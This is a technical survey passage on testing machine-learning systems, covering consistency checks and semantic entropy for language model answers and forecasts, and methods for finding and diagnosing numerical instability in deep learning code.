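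In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for probabilities on 104 questions about future events, each with three paraphrases. Because the answers were numbers, they could compare them without a judge. The highest and lowest probabilities for the same event differed by more than 0.2 on 30.8% of the questions for GPT-3.5-turbo and 12.5% for GPT-4. To measure the effect of randomness, they also asked exactly the same question four times, and found that it accounted for less than a fifth of these large differences. They checked the paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that a few may describe different events.

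### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

A tester can also sample many answers to the same question without rewording it. A model that has learned the answer should mostly repeat it, while the answers of a model that is guessing should vary more. SelfCheckGPT, an early tool described in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), samples several outputs and looks for contradictions among them. One module of a later tool, *SelfCheck-Eval*, counts words instead, on the assumption that false content contains words that are unusual among the samples. Counting words takes less computation than looking for contradictions, but it is a less direct way to compare what the answers mean.

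Farquhar and colleagues measure the scatter with semantic entropy. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten.
2. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. Each answer joins a group if it and one member of that group imply each other, and otherwise starts a new group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy is

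$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, divides the result by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. In this example, the score is 0.39.

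This version needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues' main version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to them, but the two versions performed about equally well.

If the question has a single correct answer, we can learn more from the groups than from the entropy. At most one group can be right, so at least four of the ten answers are wrong, and nine are wrong if the lone answer is correct. If the question has many correct answers ("Name a prime number"), high entropy doesn't indicate error.

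Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six language models and five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and arithmetic. On average over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the method gave a randomly chosen correct answer a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.790, so it ranked about one pair in five the wrong way round. The probability fell to 0.691 when entropy was computed without grouping the answers by meaning, and was 0.698 when the model was instead asked whether its own answer was true.

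Long texts are harder to compare, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, which takes many model calls for one paragraph. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* mentions probes, simple classifiers that avoid most of the sampling by estimating the uncertainty from the network's internal values.

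### Confident wrong answers

Ten identical wrong answers form one group, so their semantic entropy is 0. The method therefore misses stable errors, as does any test based on agreement. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to detect "confabulations", their term for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from sample to sample. *HalluScan* is less careful and takes low entropy to suggest that an answer is grounded in fact.

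Studies use the word "confabulation" in different senses. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it much as Farquhar and colleagues do, for answers that conflict across samples. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for nearly the opposite, errors that recur however the question is worded. It uses "semantic illusion" for errors that disappear when the question is reworded without changing its meaning.

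Confident errors are common even when the model has the right knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) collected such errors, which had high probability and low semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of the wrong answers models gave despite having the knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Many correct answers came with low certainty, so a stricter certainty threshold would catch more wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

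In long answers, a false claim is harder to catch when it directly follows another false claim. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims of four Qwen3 models against the web and found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on these later false claims than on those that began a run. The later claims were also more common, at 10,900 compared with 2,858. Chakrabarti suggests that once the model's text contains a false claim, the model continues from it as fluently as it would from a true one. A tester who sets an entropy threshold using short questions will probably miss many false claims in long answers.

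### Being right every time

In the Google benchmark *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) combine repeated sampling with changed questions. They wrote 136 families of four short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions in a family differ in details like names, the order of clauses or the layout of the picture. They gave each question to 18 models, six times per model.

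Their strictest score is the probability that a model gets sixteen answers in a row right, four for each question in the family. If a model answered a question correctly $c$ times out of six, the share of all possible sets of four answers that contain no error is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

and the family's score is the product of this number over its four questions. This is unforgiving. A model that makes one mistake in 24 answers is 96% accurate on a single try, but scores only $5/15$, or one third, on that family.

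The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small gaps on single answers became much larger on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the family. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, and would have scored 77.4% if failures on the four questions were independent. Each of the twelve best models failed just one question in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed any. A tester who tries only one version of a question will therefore often miss the version that the model fails.

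Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Kelly and colleagues could count these failures, including any stable errors, because they had reference answers. They also needed reference answers because the changed questions in a family don't always have the same answer as the original.

A language model compared the answers with the references. A second model reviewed the rejected answers and flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct. This suggests that few rejections were mistaken, but the audit covered only rejected answers, so it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the first model accepted.

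The scores also don't estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if a model from a selected panel had got it wrong at least once. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, but nobody measured how they would do at sixteen in a row.

### Questions that humans cannot yet answer

Some questions have no reference answers. Nobody knows today whether an event in 2035 will happen, and people can't grade a chess engine's individual judgements because it plays so much better than they do. But logic still limits which answers can all be right.

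Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation a probability of 0.5. If the correct probability of the event is $p$, the errors are $0.6 - p$ and $0.5 - (1 - p)$. They add up to 0.1 whatever $p$ is, so at least one of the two probabilities is too high by 0.05 or more.

Fluri and colleagues apply this reasoning generally. They look for metamorphic relations that people can verify even when they can't verify the answers themselves.

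In chess, they tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Swapping the two players' positions should not change the score for the player to move. Playing the only legal move should only reverse the score's sign, because it is then the other player's turn. The table gives the share of positions where scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

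| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but they do occur. In one master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but gave Black no chance after that move was played. The rows are not quite comparable, because the rotation check takes the largest difference over several versions of a board and so has more chances to find a large one. Having the engine search eight times as many positions before scoring reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A guided search for bad positions found up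 to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling.

The language models did much worse at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong above 0.2.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% |
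| Conditional probabilities satisfy Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Part of the gap between the last row and the others comes from the scoring. Bayes' rule requires $P(A \mid B)\,P(B)$ to equal $P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$, and the score is the square root of the difference between them. A difference of 0.04 is therefore enough to reach the threshold, while the negation check needs a difference of 0.2. The last row may also reflect a deeper failure of reasoning, and Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks will keep exposing errors as models improve.

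In law, the expected relation between outputs depends partly on values. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made some of the criminal records worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to a suspect but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse. Few people would defend these decisions, but they violate a legal expectation rather than a law of probability.

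They also tested a model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction. Paraphrasing the fact the model gave the most weight changed it in half of the cases where the model had predicted no violation, but in only 7% of the cases where it had predicted one.

### Coherent and wrong

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the forecasting tests to ten checks and put the results on a common scale by treating forecasts as prices in a betting market. With the earlier forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, someone could sell one ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the event happens, and another for 50 cents that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The seller collects $1.10 and pays out $1 either way.

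The score is the profit that a trader could guarantee in a market where prices shift as people trade. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues set as the threshold for failure. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but those forecasts score about 0.057, because the same gap raises the score more when a forecast is close to 0 or 1.

On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks. These rates are weak evidence about current models, because o1-mini and the GPT models above are long out of date. The question of whether consistency indicates accuracy will stay relevant for longer.

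Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Check | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
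| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |

Forecasters' scores on the conditional checks predicted their accuracy well, but on the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check tended to be less accurate. The sample of forecasters was small, and some of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

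A model can be coherent and still wrong, which is the basic objection to all these checks. Forecasts of 0.9 for an event and 0.1 for its negation are consistent even if the event is very unlikely. Paleka and colleagues' counterpart to the constant classifier, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything, passes seven of their ten checks. It fails both conditional checks in the table because $0.5 \times 0.5$ is 0.25, not 0.5, and this may partly explain why those checks track accuracy better.

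Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that prompts GPT-4o mini with several related questions and adjusts the answers to make them more consistent. The forecaster improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or forecast events more accurately. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A tester should therefore withhold some checks from the developers, because a model tuned to pass a check can do so without getting better at the task.

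## Finding numerical instability inside the computation

Most of the tests so far compare a model's final outputs. A tester can also check the calculations inside the model for numerical instability, where rounding makes a mathematically correct formula give a badly wrong result. The fault comes from how the formula is calculated, so calculating it another way can often avoid it.

### Three correct formulas that fail

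Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the logits are 12, 11 and 9. In half precision, one of the two common 16-bit formats, the largest finite number is 65,504. $e^{12}$ is about 162,755, so the computer stores it as infinity, which is called an overflow. The sum is then infinite too. The second and third probabilities come out as 0, and the first is infinity divided by infinity, which the computer stores as NaN ("not a number").

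The cure is to subtract the largest logit first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i - z_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{z_j - z_{\max}}}$$

This divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the exact answer doesn't change. The logits become 0, −1 and −3, and the probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. No exponential can now exceed 1, and the sum is at least 1, so the formula never divides by 0. Plain softmax also overflows in the 32-bit format, despite its larger range, once a logit exceeds about 88.7.

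Subtracting the largest logit doesn't protect the next step in training, which is usually to take the logarithm of a probability. In 32-bit arithmetic, a logit about 104 or more below the largest gets a probability of exactly 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le (2022), in *DeepStability*, trained a digit classifier with the plain softmax, and its parameters became NaN within a couple of passes through the data. They traced this to division by a probability that had rounded to 0. A safer method computes the log-probability directly as $z_i - z_{\max} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j - z_{\max}}$. For logits of 200 and 0, it gives the second label a log-probability of −200 rather than minus infinity.

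Logarithms also fail near 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, $\log(1 + 0.00000001)$ returns 0, although the correct value is almost exactly 0.00000001. The format can't store a number that close to 1, so the sum rounds to 1 before the program takes the logarithm. Most mathematical libraries have a function called `log1p`, which takes the small number itself and avoids the addition.

The same rounding can make a programmer's safeguard ineffective. *Exposing Numerical Bugs in Deep Learning via Gradient Back-Propagation* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that adds a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of 0. The program computes $\log(10^{-10} + 1 - p)$, where $p$ is a probability. The computer evaluates this from left to right, so $10^{-10} + 1$ rounds to 1, and if $p$ is 1 the program still takes the logarithm of 0. Writing $1 - p + 10^{-10}$ would keep the constant from being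 lost in this case. But the paper reports that rounding can also push $p$ slightly above 1 in this program, which makes the logarithm's input negative in either order. It is more reliable to replace any input below $10^{-10}$ with $10^{-10}$.

The third formula is for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Textbooks often give it as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For example, the values 9,999 and 10,001 have a mean of 10,000 and a variance of 1. Their squares are 99,980,001 and 100,020,001. Because 32-bit numbers of this size are 8 apart, both squares round down by 1. The mean of the squares then equals the square of the mean, 100,000,000, and the formula returns 0.

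In this range both terms are multiples of 8, so the formula can never return 1. It can return −8, as it does for $10{,}001 + 5/1024$ and $10{,}003 + 5/1024$, whose variance is also 1, when each step uses ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A program that takes the square root of this result to get the standard deviation will get NaN.

Kloberdanz and colleagues list Welford's algorithm as the stable replacement. It keeps a running mean $\mu$ and a running sum $S$ of squared distances, and updates both for the $n$-th value $x_n$:

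$$\mu_n = \mu_{n-1} + \frac{x_n - \mu_{n-1}}{n}, \qquad S_n = S_{n-1} + (x_n - \mu_{n-1})(x_n - \mu_n)$$

The variance is $S_n / n$, which the algorithm computes without squaring a large number. After 9,999 the mean is 9,999 and $S$ is 0. After 10,001 the mean is 10,000 and $S$ is $2 \times 1 = 2$, so the variance is $2 / 2 = 1$.

### Loud and silent failures

The softmax failure is easy to notice because it produces NaN, which, like an infinity or a crash, is an obvious sign that something went wrong. The failures of $\log(1 + 0.00000001)$ and the variance formula give no such sign, because the result is 0, an ordinary number that the program continues to use.

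Even a loud failure, such as a NaN or an infinity, can go unnoticed if nobody checks for it. Kloberdanz and colleagues found that the libraries Keras and PyTorch went on training after a network's parameters had become NaN. An infinity can also disappear before it reaches the output, since 1 divided by infinity is 0, so a tester should check the result of every operation, not just the last. A silent failure can also become loud later. For example, if a variance is wrongly computed as 0, checks for NaN and infinity detect nothing until a later step divides by it, and they then flag the division instead of the variance.

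Detecting silent failures requires an oracle with some information about the right value. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) uses six kinds of oracle, and only the first is limited to loud failures.

| Oracle | Example | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Check for infinity and NaN | Softmax, division | Loud failures |
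| Range check | A cosine similarity of 1.0000002, when the maximum is 1 | Impossible values |
| Rewritten formula | $x - (a + \log y)$ against $x - a - \log y$ | Plausible wrong values |
| More stable algorithm | Two ways to invert a matrix | Plausible wrong values |
| Another library | Cosine similarity in PyTorch and in NumPy | Plausible wrong values |
| More digits | A remainder in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic | Plausible wrong values |

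The bottom four rows are differential tests, so they need a tolerance and a reference that is actually better. Sharmin and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.000001 when comparing libraries. Their reference for matrix inversion is a method based on the Cholesky decomposition, which works only for symmetric positive definite matrices, so a disagreement on any other matrix would be a false alarm.

Range checks take little work and are sometimes enough to reveal an error. Kloberdanz and colleagues describe a remainder function that returned 128 for 2,749,682,432 divided by 36. A tester can tell this is wrong without knowing that the correct remainder is 20, because no remainder after division by 36 can exceed 35.

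Sharmin and colleagues give a harder case, the remainder of 1,933,053,808 divided by 53. The 32-bit result is 35 and the 64-bit result is 19, and both would pass a range check. The error comes from rounding the input, although they attribute it to the remainder operation. At this size 32-bit floating-point numbers are 128 apart, so the computer stores 1,933,053,824, and the remainder of that number is 35. To test the function itself, a tester should round the input to 32 bits first and then give the same rounded number to both versions.

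### The DeepStability catalogue

Kloberdanz and colleagues searched the change histories of the deep learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow to find out which methods are unstable in practice. Their public database, DeepStability, contains 252 changes related to numerical stability. The affected code includes sums, variances, probability distributions, loss functions and matrix operations.

Overflow alone accounted for 47% of the entries and loss of precision alone for 34%. These shares partly reflect the search terms. The researchers searched both libraries for "overflow" and "underflow", but only PyTorch for "precision" and "NaN", so the catalogue probably undercounts silent losses of precision. Developers are also less likely to notice and fix a silent failure.

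Developers most often fixed the problem by rewriting the formula (63 changes), followed by using more digits or a larger variable type (59), switching to a different algorithm (43) and limiting the inputs (21). In another 26 changes, they relaxed a test's tolerance or made the code ignore a test or an error message. Some of these tests were presumably too strict, but loosening a test can also hide a real fault.

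The catalogue can help find new bugs. One entry concerns the formula for the midpoint of two positions in a list, $(L + R)/2$, where $L + R$ can exceed the largest integer the variable can hold. PyTorch's developers had rewritten the formula as $L + (R - L)/2$. Kloberdanz and colleagues found the old formula in TensorFlow and submitted the same fix, which TensorFlow's developers accepted.

Testers should check each listed rewrite before using it as an oracle. One row replaces $(x + y - 1)/t$ with $(x - 1)/y + 1$, and these are equal only if $t = y$. This is probably a misprint, but a tester who copied it would get a false alarm on almost every input.

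### Searching for inputs that cause NaN

A program can contain a risky operation that no input causes to fail, so a tester still has to search for a failing input. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced an early tool for this search. It randomly changes inputs and keeps those that put the network in a new state, meaning the values in a chosen layer are far enough from any it has recorded.

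Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe loss formula. It reached 98% accuracy, and no picture in the dataset caused a numerical error. TensorFuzz found a picture that caused one in all ten of its runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples. This is a single network with a planted fault, so the result is weak evidence of how often the tool would succeed on ordinary programs. But it illustrates that a network can have a numerical fault even if it is highly accurate and runs without error on the whole dataset.

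DEBAR, introduced in *Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (2020), looks for faults without running the program. It works out the range of values that each operation could receive and flags any range that includes an invalid value. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects*, give an example with two inputs, where every input, weight and bias lies between −10 and 10:

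1. Each product of an input and a weight lies between −100 and 100, and the sum of two products between −200 and 200.
2. Adding the bias widens the range to between −210 and 210.
3. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities between 0 and 1, including 0 itself because of rounding.
4. The next operation is a logarithm, which can't accept 0, so the tool flags it.

This kind of analysis can cover all inputs at once, but it raises false alarms because ranges don't record how values depend on each other. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, simple range arithmetic gives $x - x$ a range of −1 to 1, even though it is always 0. DEBAR reduces the problem by also tracking some linear relations between values.

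Yan and colleagues compared DEBAR with their own tool, GRIST, on 63 programs with 79 known bugs. DEBAR raised 12 false alarms and missed 31 bugs. Li and colleagues inspected the misses and found that they came from PyTorch programs, in which the sequence of operations can change during a run. DEBAR could not analyse such programs, so the misses reflect its limited software support more than a general weakness of range analysis.

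GRIST runs the program and uses gradients to push it towards failure. Odena and Goodfellow had doubted that gradients could help, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary output is to NaN. GRIST avoids the difficulty by measuring how close an operation's *input* is to an invalid value. A logarithm fails at 0, for example, so the distance $f$ is simply the logarithm's input. GRIST then changes the picture $x$ step by step to reduce this distance:

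$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_t - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x_t))\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the step size, which Yan and colleagues set to 0.15, and "clip" keeps each pixel within its allowed range. The picture doesn't have to keep its label or even be recognizable, because NaN is a failure whatever the picture shows.

GRIST also alters the random numbers that a program draws. One program divides directly by such a number, so GRIST set it to 0. This failure is possible but would almost never happen in normal use, because the program draws the number from the range 0 to 16.

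GRIST found 78 of the 79 bugs within 30 minutes each, and the last one when given an hour. This result overstates how well GRIST finds bugs. Yan and colleagues had included 46 of the 63 programs because GRIST or DEBAR had already found a bug in them, so the collection leaves out bugs that neither tool could find. Later tools' scores on the same collection have the same limitation.

Li and colleagues' tool RANUM combines the two approaches. Its range analysis handles PyTorch programs and flagged all 79 bugs. RANUM then tries 100 random combinations of inputs and weights. If none of them fails, it follows the gradient from the most promising one. This confirmed every bug in all ten runs, 17 times faster than GRIST on average. In the example above, RANUM found weights and inputs for which one logit exceeds the other by about 200, so the smaller probability is exactly 0.

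A search over the weights may find values that no training would produce. RANUM therefore also tries to construct a training example that leads to weights that cause the failure, and it succeeded in 93% of runs. However, it trains for only one step on that one example, so this is still weak evidence that ordinary training would reach the failure.

RANUM also suggests repairs, usually a limit on some value. For the example network, Li and colleagues suggest keeping either the network's inputs between −1 and 1 or the logarithm's input above $10^{-38}$. With the ranges they state, the first repair doesn't work, because the weights and biases can still produce logits of 30 and −30. The larger probability $p$ then rounds to 1, so when the network computes $\log(1 - p)$, it takes the logarithm of 0. Limiting the logarithm's input does work. A tester should rerun the search after any repair.

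Li and colleagues compared RANUM's repairs with the developers' own for 53 of the bugs, and judged that 13 of those bugs needed no repair. Some projects used the network only with fixed weights or inputs that never triggered the fault, some had included the fault on purpose to test tools, and in others it occurred only when a divisor was extremely close to 0, which would hardly ever happen. A bug with a confirmed failing input may therefore not matter to the program's users.

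### Soft assertions

GRIST depends on a short list of operations whose invalid inputs people can write down, such as $x \le 0$ for a logarithm. A programmer can protect these operations with an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. For many functions, nobody knows a simple condition that rules out the bad inputs. Sharmin and colleagues compiled a database of 61 unstable functions, 56 of them from DeepStability, and could identify the inputs that cause failure for only 11.

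They therefore train a small model, called a soft assertion, to recognise dangerous inputs. It sits just before an unstable function, takes the values about to enter it, and returns one of three signals. "Increase" and "decrease" show which way to change the values to cause a failure, and "no change" means that the current values should already cause one.

To create training examples, a program tests each function on its own. It picks an input, runs the function, and uses one of the six kinds of oracle to decide whether the result is a failure. It then changes the input in steps until the outcome flips. If 10 causes a failure and 30 doesn't, the program labels 30 "decrease" and 10 "no change". Real inputs are vectors or matrices, but the method is the same. Sharmin and colleagues built soft assertions for 25 of the functions. Each is a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many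 decision trees, trained on about 40,000 examples.

These models aren't very accurate. Their average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, was between 0.61 and 0.67 depending on the type of input. Guessing among three equally common labels would score about 0.33. The soft assertion's mistakes waste time but don't cause false alarms, because it only guides the search. When it returns "no change", the fuzzer runs the function and checks the result with the real oracle.

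For the other two signals, the fuzzer uses gradients to work out how to change the program's input so that the values at the function move in the suggested direction. It also records earlier attempts, so if the signal was "increase" at 10 and "decrease" at 100, the next input will be between them.

The table compares the fuzzer with three others on the 79 known bugs and on 15 further programs from GitHub. Atheris is Google's general-purpose fuzzer for Python.

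| Tool | Known bugs found (of 79) | Bugs found in 15 GitHub programs |
|---|---|---|
| Soft assertions | 79 | 13 |
| RANUM | 79 | 3 |
| GRIST | 78 | 3 |
| Atheris | 25 | 3 |

The soft assertions did better on the GitHub programs largely because they cover more functions and more kinds of failure. For example, GRIST and RANUM check only for infinities and NaN, so they couldn't have reported a wrong result from a linear equation solver. At the time of publication, developers had confirmed one of the 13 bugs, and some of the others may not need a repair, like the 13 that Li and colleagues set aside.

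One silent failure came from a guard against division by zero. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and divides by their lengths. To avoid dividing by 0, PyTorch treats any length below $10^{-8}$ as $10^{-8}$. Sharmin and colleagues describe a vector of length $9.2 \times 10^{-9}$, for which the similarity came out as 0.840 instead of 0.910. The program calculated its output from this similarity and returned 0.160 instead of 0.090. The guard is deliberate, so whether this counts as a bug depends on whether the program needs vectors that short.

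The most striking case is less convincing. A model that looks for tumours in brain scans gave several scans with visible tumours a score just below 0.5, which counts as "no tumour". Sharmin and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in how the program sets its initial weights. After they changed how it sets them, the model classified the scans correctly. But new initial weights produce a different trained model, which could be better for reasons unrelated to rounding. Scores of 0.498 to 0.499 across several scans also suggest that the network has learned very little. A more direct test would be to run the *same* trained weights with more digits of precision. If the scores stayed near 0.499, rounding during prediction would not be the cause.

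### Oracles written by language models

All these tools rely on people to choose the oracle for each function. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents TransFuzz, which has language models write the oracles. It starts from 7,466 past bug reports for PyTorch. From each report, a language model extracts the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the bug and a way to detect it. TransFuzz then looks for functions that do similar things, and a language model writes a test for each, with an oracle adapted to the new function.

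TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch and 48 crashes across PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore. Comparing CPU and GPU results, a common oracle for libraries, would have missed 30 of the 31 silent bugs. Most of the silent bugs aren't numerical, since 14 are functions that don't behave as expected and seven are wrong messages. Only a few involve a wrong result or gradient.

The main risk is that the oracle is wrong. One old bug report concerned multiplication, where $a \times b$ should equal $b \times a$. A language model applied this rule to `fmod`, which computes remainders, and reported a bug when swapping the inputs changed the result. But the rule is false for remainders, since 7 divided by 3 leaves 1 and 3 divided by 7 leaves 3.

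TransFuzz caught this mistake by having a language model review each alarm. The model read the original report and a log of the values computed during the test, then checked whether the oracle could raise an alarm even if the function were correct. After this review, only about 71% of the reported silent bugs were real.

One false alarm also misled PyTorch's developers at first. TransFuzz ran the same attention function, a standard part of language models, in PyTorch's normal mode and in a mode that first compiles the code to make it faster. The gradients differed, and the developers gave the report high priority. After several rounds of discussion, they concluded that the compiler had changed the arithmetic, producing only acceptable rounding differences.

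## Telling instability from ordinary rounding

A tester can often settle a question like the one about TransFuzz's gradients by deciding whether the difference comes from harmless noise, a label change at a near tie, an ill-conditioned input, or an unstable or faulty computation, the only case in which the arithmetic is at fault.

### Five checks

Suppose two runs of the same model on the same input gave different outputs, for example on two chips, or before and after compilation.

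1. Repeat each run with nothing changed, including any other inputs processed alongside. If a run doesn't reproduce its own output, record how much it varies. A difference between the two runs means little unless it is larger than that.
2. Compare where the two outputs contain infinities and NaN.
3. Run the model again with more digits, for instance in 64-bit arithmetic if both runs used 32-bit. This gives a reference from which to measure each run's error.
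4. Compare each error with what rounding should produce. If it is much larger, change the input and parameters of the reference run by about one rounding error, and see whether its output moves as far.
5. If the label changed, compare the margin in the reference run with the error that rounding should produce.

The second check has to come before any subtraction. In standard floating-point arithmetic, "greater than" is false whenever one side is NaN. A test that reports a failure when $|a - b| > 0.001$ therefore passes when $a$ is NaN and $b$ is 3, because the difference is NaN. *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (Duan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes XAMT, a tool that compares equivalent functions from seven deep learning libraries. XAMT avoids this error by comparing the positions of NaN, then the positions and signs of infinities, before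 subtracting the remaining numbers.

XAMT accepts two outputs that have NaN in the same places. This is reasonable because XAMT deliberately feeds NaN into functions, but a model that returns NaN for an ordinary photograph has failed even if both runs agree. Such values are worth checking for. In *The Seeds of the FUTURE Sprout from History*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested three newer libraries and found 148 bugs, 93 of which involved NaN or infinity in a function's inputs or settings.

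For the third check, the tester should convert the stored 32-bit parameters and inputs to 64 bits, so that all the runs start from the same numbers. The 64-bit reference can still be wrong because it uses the same formula. For example, $\log(1 + 10^{-17})$ returns 0 in 64-bit arithmetic, just as $\log(1 + 10^{-8})$ does in 32-bit. Higher precision also doesn't correct mistakes in the program's logic. If the formula is in doubt, the tester needs an independent implementation.

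Running the same library on another chip may not be an independent enough check. Duan and colleagues took 50 inputs on which libraries gave inconsistent results and ran the affected functions on both a CPU and a GPU. The results from the two chips agreed every time. A majority vote among libraries isn't conclusive either, and Duan and colleagues don't treat the majority's answer as the truth.

The fourth check is sometimes very easy. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small PyTorch model that pads an array, splits it in half and subtracts one half from the other. At one position, the ordinary version returned −1.7754 and the compiled version −2.3608. Padding and splitting only copy numbers, so only the subtraction can introduce rounding error, and in 32-bit arithmetic that error is about 0.0000001. The difference was millions of times larger. The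 compiler had merged the steps on the false assumption that a certain value had to be positive.

The results of the checks determine the case.

| Case | Error against the reference | Effect of a rounding-sized change to the reference run | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless noise | About what rounding should produce | Small | Same |
| Near tie | About what rounding should produce | Small, but can change the label | Changes |
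| Ill-conditioned input | Much larger | About as large as the error | May change |
| Unstable or faulty computation | Much larger, or NaN or infinity in one run | Much smaller than the error | May change |

### Conditioning and stability

The last two rows both involve large errors. To separate them, numerical analysts split an output error into two factors:

$$\text{relative output error} \;\lesssim\; \text{condition number} \times \text{relative backward error}$$

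The backward error is the smallest change to the input that would make the computed output exactly right. If it is tiny, the computer has solved a problem almost identical to the one it was given. A method is backward stable if its backward error is always about the size of a rounding error.

The condition number measures how strongly the exact function magnifies small relative changes to its input. For a smooth function $f$ of one number it is

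$$\kappa(x) = \left| \frac{x f'(x)}{f(x)} \right|$$

The condition number depends only on the function and the input, so rewriting the program can't reduce it. An input is ill-conditioned when its condition number is large.

The natural logarithm of 1.0001 is about 0.000099995, and the condition number of $\ln x$ there is $1/|\ln x|$, or about 10,000. The 32-bit format can't hold 1.0001 exactly and stores about 1.0001000166, a relative error of 0.0000000166. The exact logarithm of the stored number is about 0.000100012, a relative error of 0.000166, which is about 10,000 times the error in the input. No method of computing the logarithm can fix this, because the error is already in the stored input.

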